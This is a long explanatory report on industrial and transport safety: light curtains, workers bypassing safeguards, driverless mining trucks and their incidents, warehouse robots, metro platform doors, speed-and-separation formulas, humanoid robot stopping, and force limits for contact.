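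As at a gate, the reset button should be out of reach from inside, and whoever presses it should be able to see the whole area. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that designers must now calculate the distance to the button. If someone could be hidden from view, a second sensor inside is the better solution. A press user proposed one in a letter to OSHA (1998), because some operators looked away while pressing the run buttons and could start a stroke with a person in the press. The second curtain would scan across the lower die and be active only near the top of each stroke. The user thought someone would have to be "extraordinarily negligent" to walk into a working press, but still wanted to guard against it.

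Some machines restart without a reset as soon as the sensor is clear. This is particularly dangerous when an object has blocked the sensor, because removing the object also removes the stop signal. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a 1987 accident in which a worker entered a machine that stacked bags of sugar. He moved a crooked bag that had apparently been blocking a safety light beam, and the machine started and crushed him. The forklift death that Layne mentions was probably a similar accident. Claims Journal (2019) reports that it happened at a bottled-water plant in Washington state in December 2015. The debris was a strip of plastic interfering with the forklift's sensors, and when the worker removed it, the forks came down on him.

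The standard for driverless trucks has a clause on avoiding automatic restart, but allows it in some places. Whether it is allowed depends on the type of zone, the truck's speed and the clearance around it, according to a table from the standard in a white paper by TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company. A truck that a worker had to reset each time it stopped for a passer-by would be of little use in a busy warehouse.

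### The case for not recognising people

A sensor that stops a machine for anything that enters has a strong advantage over one that must recognise a person. It does not have to fit the person into a category, which the car in Tempe failed to do with a pedestrian. A light curtain will still stop the machine if a worker crouches, wears a costume or carries a ladder. Laser scanners are a partial exception because very dark clothing reflects less light, but makers can test for that with a dark cylinder.

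A light curtain is also simple to test. If a thin rod interrupts it everywhere, anything thicker will too, so the inspector doesn't need to try every kind of person. Systems that recognise people can't be tested this way. DGUV Test's procedure for them uses a person between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall, who stands or kneels in at least 20 places and is partly hidden in at least 10 more. How the system responds to a posture that nobody tried remains unknown. The test is also done without heavy rain, dust or fog. On a light curtain, dust is more likely to cause an unnecessary stop than a missed person.

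Unnecessary stops reduce production, though, which gives people a reason to bypass the sensor. Better design can make these stops less frequent. In DGUV's mixed-reality experiment, people strayed into a box-shaped detection zone significantly more often than into a spherical one, which took up less space and had no corners. An outer warning zone also reduced intrusions, but marking the zone on the floor had little effect. Participants differed widely in how often they strayed into the zone.

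### How often people defeat safeguards

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were bypassed or disabled on 27.2% of machines in the companies they knew, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. A quarter said this had already caused an accident there, and half knew of a case where a manager was aware of it.

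The survey's figures are estimates rather than inspection results, and they come from volunteers whom DGUV recruited at trade fairs and through advertisements. People who care about the problem may have been more likely to answer, but workers may hide a bypassed sensor from a safety officer, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

An older German study found a higher figure. DGUV reported in 2006 that, according to about 1,000 experts, people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The newer report describes that study as one of metalworking machines, and its own estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%, so that comparison shows no improvement. Even so, most respondents to the newer survey believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the past decade.

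People defeat presence sensors less often than gates. Of the respondents, 14.9% said that people frequently or permanently defeated protective devices, a group that includes light barriers, mats and two-hand controls, compared with 45.4% for movable guards and 32.1% for fixed ones. DGUV attributes the difference to the devices getting in the way less. False stops tempt people to defeat sensors, but apparently less than having to open a gate tempts them to defeat guards. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%) as the occasion for defeating a safeguard. Many of the deaths in Layne's count happened during the same kind of work.

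Bypassing a sensor can lead to severe injury. Food Engineering's *Recent accidents spur OSHA to launch new initiatives* (2015) reports that a water-bottling company in Florida let workers enter a palletiser's safety cage and bypass two photocells. A 50-year-old temporary worker was removing a jammed pallet when he unknowingly activated another photocell, which controlled the elevator. The elevator trapped him against the conveyor and left him permanently disabled.

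Of the German respondents, 72.4% said that "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that can tell people from machinery, would do most to prevent people from defeating safeguards. Such a camera could ignore the pallet and stop the machine only for the worker, which would remove much of the need for muting and the temptation to bypass. But it could also detect a person, misclassify them as a pallet and let the machine keep running, an error that a light curtain cannot make.

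## Keeping people out of whole sites: mines, warehouses and metros

A driverless mining truck can't work inside a robot cage, but the mine can similarly control who gets near it by closing every road the truck uses. The closed area is a segregated operating domain, meaning a workplace, or part of one, where machines run by themselves because somebody controls which people and vehicles enter.

A company may restrict a driverless car's operating domain to certain streets, speeds and weather, but anyone can still step off the kerb there, so the car has to cope with people in its path. A machine in a segregated domain can be much simpler, provided that the entry controls work.

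### Driverless trucks in mines

ISO 17757, the safety standard for driverless earth-moving machines, defines an autonomous operating zone as a "designated area in which machines are authorised to operate in autonomous mode". The definition doesn't mention people, but *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline from Australia's NSW Resources Regulator that quotes it, says that workers still enter these zones to inspect and repair machines, maintain the roads and change shifts on vehicles that have drivers.

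*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) gives a worldwide total of 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. By April 2026 Komatsu alone had commissioned 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks, according to CIM Magazine.

A central control system gives each truck a route on a digital map of the mine and reserves the stretch ahead of it, called the permission line. Every staffed vehicle in the zone carries a beacon that broadcasts its position, and the system draws a safety boundary around the vehicle. If that boundary crosses a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. Drivers of staffed vehicles can see the trucks and their permission lines on a screen in the cab. The system protects these drivers by tracking their vehicles' positions, so it does not have to recognise the drivers themselves.

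The map works alongside ordinary entry controls. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends separating driverless and staffed vehicles where possible, controlling the entrances and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Its reporting rules treat a stationary truck as safe, so a mine must report a truck that starts without the all-clear or fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start.

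Canadian Mining Journal's *Western Australia launches code for autonomous mining systems* describes the code as the world's first and says it followed an August 2014 collision at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. But the code took 18 months to develop, so work on it must have begun before the collision.

Underground tunnels have few entrances, so a loader's working area can work much like a robot cell. Slides from the Holmes Safety Association (2023) describe a pair of electronic barriers at every access point to this area, one for equipment and one for people. Breaking either barrier shuts down the loader. In an emergency, workers are expected to break the barriers on purpose so they can get through safely.

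### When the map and the ground disagree

At Jimblebar, a control room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the intersection where it was to turn existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know that the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

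At that speed a truck travels 11 metres each second before its brakes take effect, so detection is a poor substitute for keeping the routes apart, even when the sensors work.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that the Western Australian regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a staffed vehicle crossed a truck's permission line and made it brake. The vehicles collided in seven of these cases. The regulator selected events it thought the industry should know about, so the summaries show how the system fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

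The screen in the cab, meant to prevent such encounters, contributed to several of them. One driver misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it. Another came within about four metres of a truck while looking at a screen between the front seats, outside the normal field of view. A third drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a truck that had braked. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect this driver trusted the truck to stop, and warn that the same behaviour could be fatal on a slippery road.

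Unlike a steel fence, a boundary that exists only in software can also fail because someone enters the wrong data or forgets to set it. At one mine, an incorrect update sent a driverless drill across a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from a staffed drill. At another mine, trucks drove into areas that light-vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock on the system.

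Even so, driverless haulage has probably made mines safer overall. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite an analysis of haul truck incidents at Jimblebar, which found that the incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. This compares one mine before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed, and deaths may not have fallen at the same rate as incidents. But driverless trucks have slid, rolled over and been struck by lightning with no driver on board to be injured.

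More recent incidents come from western Canada, in the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) and its later issues.

| Week | People and staffed vehicles | Driverless trucks that ended up in the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December 2025 | A worker boarded a truck without the required protection | 5 |
| 27 April–3 May 2026 | An unauthorised vehicle entered a zone | 0 |
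| 1–7 June 2026 | Two unauthorised vehicles entered a zone | 0 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | A light vehicle entered a truck's path, and the truck stopped about 3 m away | 2 |
| 10–16 August 2026 | A light vehicle entered a zone without the required protection | 2 |

These are weeks with notable incidents, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, but they do show that unauthorised entry remains a problem more than ten years after the Australian code. The trucks that left their lanes are a different problem, since the map protects a driver in the opposite lane only if the truck stays in its own. Most of these trucks had slid. In Western Australia, hard braking meant to bring a truck to a safe state sometimes made a slide worse and carried the truck out of its lane.

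A boundary on a map also does not stop flying objects. In July 2026 a tyre burst on a loaded driverless truck and threw debris about 52 metres towards three workers in a drilling area. The Government of British Columbia recorded that two of them went to first aid with headaches.

### On foot, without a beacon

A person on foot who carries no beacon does not appear on the map. A worker who drives into the zone has only the vehicle's safety boundary, which stays with the vehicle when the worker climbs out.

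Two driverless trucks nearly killed two operators in Western Australia in December 2019. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how a communications trailer failed and the trucks stopped. The trucks were still connected and had stopped because staffed vehicles nearby had lost contact, but staff assumed the trucks had lost their own connection and sent the operators to drive them away. Following instructions, workers switched off the staffed vehicles one by one. When they switched off the last, its safety boundary disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

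The trucks were in a mode that made them wait, which the operators mistook for one that made the trucks safe to approach. The trucks also did not detect a person about to board, which WorkSafe WA lists as another cause. Several people had followed what they thought was the procedure, but each step they took to make the area safe removed some of the operators' protection.

The only remaining safeguard for someone without a beacon is the truck's own sensors. Caterpillar describes a lidar with 64 lasers that fires more than a million pulses a second and detects solid objects in the truck's path. Presence sensing of this kind helps only if the person is in view and far enough away for the truck to stop. It can also fail on objects that should be easy to detect, as in 2018, when a driverless drill drove into a parked light vehicle.

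Under the NSW guideline, mines should plan for pedestrians "whether authorised to be in a work area or not" and assume that an unintended encounter with a machine could be fatal. *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet on collisions from the NSW Resources Regulator, lists both separating people from machines and proximity detection among the critical controls. Including both is sensible because they protect against different failures.

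Some people have to work close to the trucks every day. According to Australia's Mining Monthly, people and driverless trucks were usually kept apart except during loading, because no manufacturer had automated the excavator. It reports an accident in Queensland in which communications came back after an interruption while an excavator operator was returning to the cab. A driverless truck already lined up for loading reversed into the excavator. The operator was not hurt.

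BHP and a union disagree about how much workers are still exposed to self-driving trucks at Escondida, a copper mine in Chile. In *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, BHP says it has "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material is moving in the open pit. Patricio Tapia, the union's leader, says workers still do jobs such as road maintenance in the area. Removing the drivers eliminates most of the exposure, but BHP's claim to have eliminated all of it is hard to reconcile with Tapia's account.

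### Warehouse floors

Amazon's best-known warehouse robots are low, wheeled machines that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of a fenced floor. They navigate by markers on the floor, and central software plans their routes so they don't collide. Nobody walks on the floor in normal operation.

But items fall off the shelves and robots break down, so workers sometimes have to go in. In the original procedure, a trained worker used the system to mark the squares of floor they needed, and the software routed the robots around those squares. As with the drill boundary in the mine, the worker's safety depended on marking the right squares.

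In 2018 Amazon began issuing these workers with an electronic vest, a belt with braces. The robots detect it from a distance and slow down, and the software changes the robots' routes. Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon Robotics, told TechCrunch in January 2019 that workers no longer had to mark out the squares themselves. The vest moves with the person, so it avoids the problem the two operators had in Western Australia, where the signal came from a parked vehicle, but it doesn't protect a worker who forgets to put it on.

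Many newer warehouse robots work among people. Amazon's Proteus, introduced in 2022, carries carts through areas where people are walking, and other companies' robots share the aisles with workers who pick goods by hand. These robots rely on their own sensors, such as laser scanners, to detect people, because nobody controls who comes near them.

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers no longer have to walk between shelves, so managers can demand more items per hour. The workers stand in one place and repeat the same reaching and twisting movements.

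In 2020 the journalist Will Evans, of the investigative outlet Reveal, published an analysis of internal injury records from 150 Amazon warehouses. Between 2016 and 2019, serious injuries, meaning those that led to days off work or restricted duties, were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without. Amazon disputed the conclusion and attributed its high injury numbers partly to thorough recording and to keeping injured people off work until they were ready to return. For 2022 the company reported 15% fewer recorded injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries per hour worked at its robotic sites than at its other sites.

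Neither comparison shows how the robots affect injuries, because robotic warehouses also differ from others in size, goods and pace of work. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran tried to isolate the effect in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, using injury data that Amazon's warehouses reported to OSHA. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more of the less severe ones. This would make sense if robots take over some of the heavy and dangerous work and leave people with faster, more repetitive tasks.

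None of these studies measures how well the fence works, since most warehouse injuries are strains and sprains, not collisions with robots. The 77 severe robot accidents that Sanders, Şener and Chen counted came from all US industries, not just warehouses. Keeping people off the robots' floor appears to prevent collisions, but it doesn't change how fast people have to work beside that floor.

### Metros and the gap at the platform edge

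A metro line is already closed to the public along most of its length, because it runs through tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. In fully unattended operation, trains run with no staff on board, and the control system handles departures, doors and most faults. Kobe opened such a line in 1981 and Lille in 1983. IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban trains, covers only trains on track separated from other traffic.

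People can most easily get onto the track from the platform, where crowds stand one step away. Many driverless lines separate the platform from the track with doors that open only when a train has stopped in the right place. These doors work as interlocked gates, since the train normally cannot leave until signals confirm that both its own doors and the platform doors are closed and locked.

Other lines leave the platform open and detect people on the track. Nuremberg uses beams across the track at its stations, and Vancouver's SkyTrain has sensors beside its platforms that stop trains when something falls onto the track. This works only if the train is far enough away to stop in time. A train that enters a station at 60 km/h and brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared needs about 107 metres to stop, roughly the length of a platform. It would probably hit someone who fell just in front of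 it, whereas a closed platform door would have prevented the fall.

The evidence for platform doors is strong, although it mostly concerns suicide and comes largely from lines with drivers. Yong Woon Chung and colleagues (2016) compared South Korean stations before and after the doors were fitted and found 89% fewer suicide deaths. A study of Hong Kong's railways found a reduction of about 60%. These figures support closing the platform edge, but they are weak evidence on whether removing the driver makes a line safer.

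Platform doors create a new hazard in the space between them and the train. The platform doors and the train doors can each usually detect an object that blocks them from closing. A person standing between the two blocks neither, so both can close and send the signal that allows the train to leave.

On 22 January 2022, a platform door caught an elderly woman as she got off a train at Qi'an Road station on Shanghai's driverless Line 15. A member of staff tried to free her, but she died. The operator's first public statement did not explain why the safeguards failed, so it would be wrong to assume that the sensors did not detect her. The staff member beside her knew she was trapped, which suggests that staff need a quick and obvious way to hold the train.

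Passengers have also died between the train and the platform doors on lines with drivers, in Beijing in 2014 and in Seoul in 2016. But a driver can at least check the gap. Some Chinese stations have a vertical strip of lights at the far end of the platform, and anything in the gap hides part of the strip from the driver's view. A driverless line needs either a sensor, such as a laser beam along the gap, or a gap too narrow for a person to stand in.

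Platform doors keep passengers away from trains, but the doors need repairs, and a worker may have to make them from the track side. In May 2016 a train killed a 19-year-old contractor who was repairing a door this way at Guui station in Seoul. Similar maintenance deaths happen in robot cells, where workers also have to go past the barrier to do repairs.

### What a closed site costs

Closing a site to people requires more than fencing it off. According to the Western Australian code, a mine should adapt its layout, roads and schedules to driverless trucks, and some sites may not be suitable. The benefits of driverless mining are clearest in large mines that move material continuously. It may be difficult where the ore is geologically complex.

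Someone also has to decide who may enter. One controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues looked after about 25 trucks, and routine requests for access interrupted work that needed concentration. A researcher who visited several control rooms often saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. Mines that remove people from the pit may therefore depend heavily on a few tired controllers.

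In a warehouse, the main drawbacks of keeping people out are lost space and time. People can't use the robots' floor for anything else, and each worker who goes in to pick up a dropped box forces the robots to slow down or take a longer route. Robots that share the aisles with people avoid these problems, and a company can add them to an existing building without fencing off a large part of it.

Keeping people off the track requires metros to run in tunnels or on viaducts, without level crossings. Platform doors also require every train to stop precisely and have its doors in the same places. This makes it difficult to run old and new trains on one line, and a city that wants to do so may have to leave its platforms open and rely on sensors on the track.

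## Slowing and stopping according to distance

A fence takes up floor space even when nobody is near the robot, and a light curtain stops the robot completely even if it was moving slowly. Speed and separation monitoring wastes less space and time. It measures the distance between robot and person many times a second, and slows or stops the robot when that distance becomes too short for the robot to stop before the person reaches it.

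An engineer calculates the position of a light curtain once, from the machine's full stopping time, and then fixes the curtain to the floor. Under speed and separation monitoring, the required distance changes as the robot and the person move. A slow robot stops sooner than a fast one, so the robot can slow down to let people come closer and speed up again when they walk away.

### The required distance

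ISO published the formula in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a simplified version with constant speeds:

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

S<sub>p</sub> is the distance that must separate the person from the robot at the moment of measurement. S<sub>h</sub> is how far the person can walk during the reaction time and the braking time. S<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before it begins to brake, and S<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. C is the allowance for reaching, as in the formula for light curtains. Z<sub>d</sub> and Z<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

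Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1.0 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes uniformly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. The three allowances add up to 0.2 metres. The last column shows the same robot moving at half the speed and braking equally hard.

| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
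|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S<sub>h</sub> | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S<sub>r</sub> | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking distance, S<sub>s</sub> | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances, C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub> | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance, S<sub>p</sub> | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

Halving the speed shortens the required distance by 0.40 metres, and 0.24 metres of that comes from the person having less time to walk. If the slower robot still took 0.3 seconds to stop, the distance would shrink only to 0.97 metres.

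A controller can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed it may allow at the distance it has just measured. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the solution for uniform braking, which can be written as

v<sub>max</sub> = √(v<sub>h</sub>² + (aT<sub>r</sub>)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>h</sub>

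Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T<sub>r</sub> is the reaction time, d is the measured distance, and C covers all the allowances. The robot in the example may move at 1.9 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 1.0 when the person is 1.09 metres away. At 0.36 metres it must be stationary, because the person could cover 0.16 metres during the reaction time and the allowances account for the other 0.20 metres.

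The required distance depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to walk. A system that doesn't measure a person's speed normally uses a fixed 1.6 metres per second. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes half that because its workspace is small, and calls the resulting distance conservative. With its other values, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second it would be about 0.53 metres, so the lower figure protects someone already standing at the bench better than someone who walks up to it.

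### What the sensors have to measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built an early test system, described in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012). Laser scanners measure the position and velocity of "humans (or any moving objects)" in the workspace. The software combines these with the robot's reported position and velocity, calculates the safe distance, and signals the robot to stop or restart.

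Such a system usually measures the distance to anything other than the robot and fixtures whose positions it has stored. Like a light curtain, it does not need to recognise people. The standards don't prescribe a type of sensor. Joe Falco, a NIST engineer quoted in Tech Briefs' *How do collaborative robots spot human operators*, says the choice is mainly up to the integrator, the company that installs the robot. He mentions cameras and light curtains as options, and says NIST used laser scanners at ankle level.

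A scanner at ankle level doesn't detect an arm stretched out above it. ISO 13855 includes an allowance of 1.2 metres for reaching over a horizontal zone. Using this instead of the 0.2 metres above would raise the example's required distance from 1.09 metres to more than 2 metres. The 0.2 metres is realistic only if the sensor can detect hands.

A scanner also can't measure anything behind the first object its beam hits. If a person steps behind a cabinet, the area may appear empty and the robot may speed up. Treating every hidden patch of floor as occupied would be safe, but in a crowded cell it would keep the robot slow or stationary much of the time. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012), the NIST team adapted a tracker that used several laser scanners, adding a check for blocked views.

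Two members of that team, Marvel and Norcross, examined the formula's inputs in a 2017 paper on implementing it in robot cells. The robot's stopping time is one of the harder inputs to determine, because it varies with speed, load and how far the arm is extended. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers must now supply stopping data at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension. The requirement applies only to robots without a safety function that limits their stopping time or distance.

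### Stops, speed and output

A robot that keeps a large distance from people can run fast, but passers-by will often trigger a stop. With a smaller distance, it stops less often but has to run slowly or brake harder, and heavy robots can't brake much harder without straining their drives or the workpiece. The most productive distance therefore depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

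Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, measured how people moved in two working factory cells. Each cell already had a laser scanner with two boundaries. The robot ran at full speed when nobody was inside the outer boundary, slowed steadily as a person came closer, and stopped when the person crossed the inner one. A separate camera recorded where people went over several shifts. They then replayed those movements on a computer with different inner boundaries, counted the stops each would have caused, and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower running.

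For one cell, the proposed inner boundary was 1.435 metres, down from 1.744. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test. The researchers call their results indicative, which is fair for a test of two cells. Camera errors could not make the cells less safe, because a safety engineer had to approve any change and the original scanner still stopped the robot.

Only two companies agreed to take part, and they were reluctant to change a cell that had already passed safety approval, since any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do.

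Parma and colleagues found a much larger gain, mostly in simulation. Their standard controller assumed that people approach at a constant 1.6 metres per second and kept the robot on its exact path. Their two alternatives used the person's measured acceleration and let the robot swerve. Each controller ran the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recorded human movements.

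| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Prediction, free to swerve | 994 | 63% |
| Prediction, limited swerving and variable speed | 789 | 93% |

The controllers differ in two ways, so the figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction and how much from being allowed to leave the path. A robot that swerves may also hit a fixture or confuse the person beside it.

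In tests on a real robot arm, the controller with limited swerving sometimes let the robot keep moving towards a person when the predicted distance was already below the minimum. This happened when someone approached too quickly for the robot to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest fixing this with a larger allowance, which would reduce the gain in output. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is therefore too strong, because the guarantee holds only if people accelerate as the model assumes and the robot can brake as hard as the model requires.

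Better prediction also requires knowing more about the person. This system used a camera that located 18 points on a human body, with a radar as a check. If the camera software fails to recognise a human body, it has no points to measure the distance from, whereas a plain scanner would still detect an obstacle.

### Why the robot alone cannot be called safe

Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers complete installations, absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Installations must now follow the annex on calculating the separation distance to comply, while the annex on contact force limits is only guidance.

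The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that "only the application" can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the robot, the workpiece, the program and any supporting machinery. The same arm could carry either of ISO's example loads, a small but harmful one, such as a hot metal bolt, or a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

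The terms in the separation formula depend on the sensor's accuracy, the controller's delay, the load and the direction from which people approach. A robot maker knows few of these when the arm leaves the factory. A buyer who moves a robot to a new bench may have to recalculate the distance, even if the robot worked safely at the old one.

The standard divides robots into two classes by how dangerous they are. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Class I covers very weak robots, whose control functions can usually meet a lower level of reliability, and Class II covers the rest. But even a very weak robot can injure someone if it is holding a blade. The default reliability level is higher for a protective stop than for an emergency stop.

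Countries have adopted the new edition at different speeds. The European Union listed it in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so machines that follow it are now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers. The United States and Canada, which publish their own versions, were working on adoption in February 2025, and both versions were expected later that year, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

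### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The protections described so far work only if a stopped robot is harmless. An arm bolted to the floor usually is, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stand. If a safety circuit cuts the power while it is walking, the robot falls over and may land on the person the circuit was meant to protect.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The Siemens researchers surrounded a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, with ordinary safety equipment. The robot carried cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space with a light curtain across the open side. When something broke the curtain's beams, a safety controller sent a wireless signal, and the robot's balancing software brought it to a standing halt.

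Engineers can calculate the reliability of the curtain and the controller by established methods. In a conventional machine they can do the same for the last step, because two switches cut the power. Siemens puts the rate for such a pair at about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid, the last step depends on the maker's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer and has no established failure rate. The stop as a whole therefore can't be certified.

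The robot is also slow to stop. Detection and signalling normally took about a tenth of a second, but the robot needed another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first, and halting too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

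The researchers also interrupted the radio link or the controller 12 times, and the robot stopped upright every time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row would not be surprising even if the robot fell in one attempt out of ten.

Other researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to estimate whether the robot could still reach a stable posture if someone pressed the emergency stop now, so that the robot can avoid states from which it couldn't. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between stopping upright and a controlled fall, which can be better than forcing an upright stop during a fast run or a sharp turn. Its stopping software succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts with the G1.

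About 6,500 attempts still failed. Because the simulated attempts deliberately started from unfamiliar movements, they are a poor guide to how often a robot would fall in a factory, but a failure rate of 3.6% per stop would be far too high for a safety function. A controlled fall may limit damage to the robot without protecting anyone beside it. A robot 1.3 metres tall, about the height of the G1, can land on someone more than a metre from its feet, and the separation formula has no term for the reach of a fall.

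### Humanoids in factories and theme parks

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. ISO lists the text as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies can still ask for large changes. A second part, on installing the robots in workplaces, will follow.

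Companies are shipping humanoids without waiting for it. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms.

Digit humanoids made by Agility Robotics, an American company, have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the earlier models had to work behind physical barriers, so those hours are poor evidence of how safe the robots are near people. The Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, works without barriers and is designed to detect people nearby and then stop or sit down. Sitting makes sense for a legged robot because it has less far to fall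 if it loses its balance.

Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and other public venues. The draft standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover robots in those venues even when it is finished.

The injuries reported so far happened in such places. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an Asia Business Daily article, describes a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. A kindergarten boy leaned in close to a G1 during a programmed spinning kick, and its foot hit him in the stomach. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. In March, a G1 had injured another child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi province.

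*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". That is plausible if it was performing a stored routine, as a caged factory arm does, but this robot had no cage. A barrier would have kept the boy out of range. A sensor might not have been enough, because a robot in the middle of a spinning kick is on one leg, when an immediate stop is most likely to make it fall.

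## Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting means restricting a robot's speed, mass and force so that contact stays below set pain or injury limits. The robot may touch a person it never detected, so safety depends on the contact being tolerable. The method is an important test of whether shared spaces require either barriers or a model of people. The robot has no barrier, and its only model of people is the limits its designers set.

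Force-limited collaborative robots don't have to sense the people around them. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for designers, describes robots that work without fences or light curtains. Torque or force sensors in the arm register resistance, and a safety function stops the arm if the resistance exceeds a set value. The arm reacts the same way to a shoulder, a shelf or a jammed part. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers reduce the load further without needing a signal.

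### Clamping and brief impact

A robot can trap a hand against a table, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, or bump an arm that is free to recoil, which ISO calls transient contact. Transient contact lasts less than half a second. Most tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one, so the limits for transient contact are twice as high, except on the skull and face.

| Body region | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, brief impact | Pressure limit, clamping |
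|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 N | 300 N | 190–220 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

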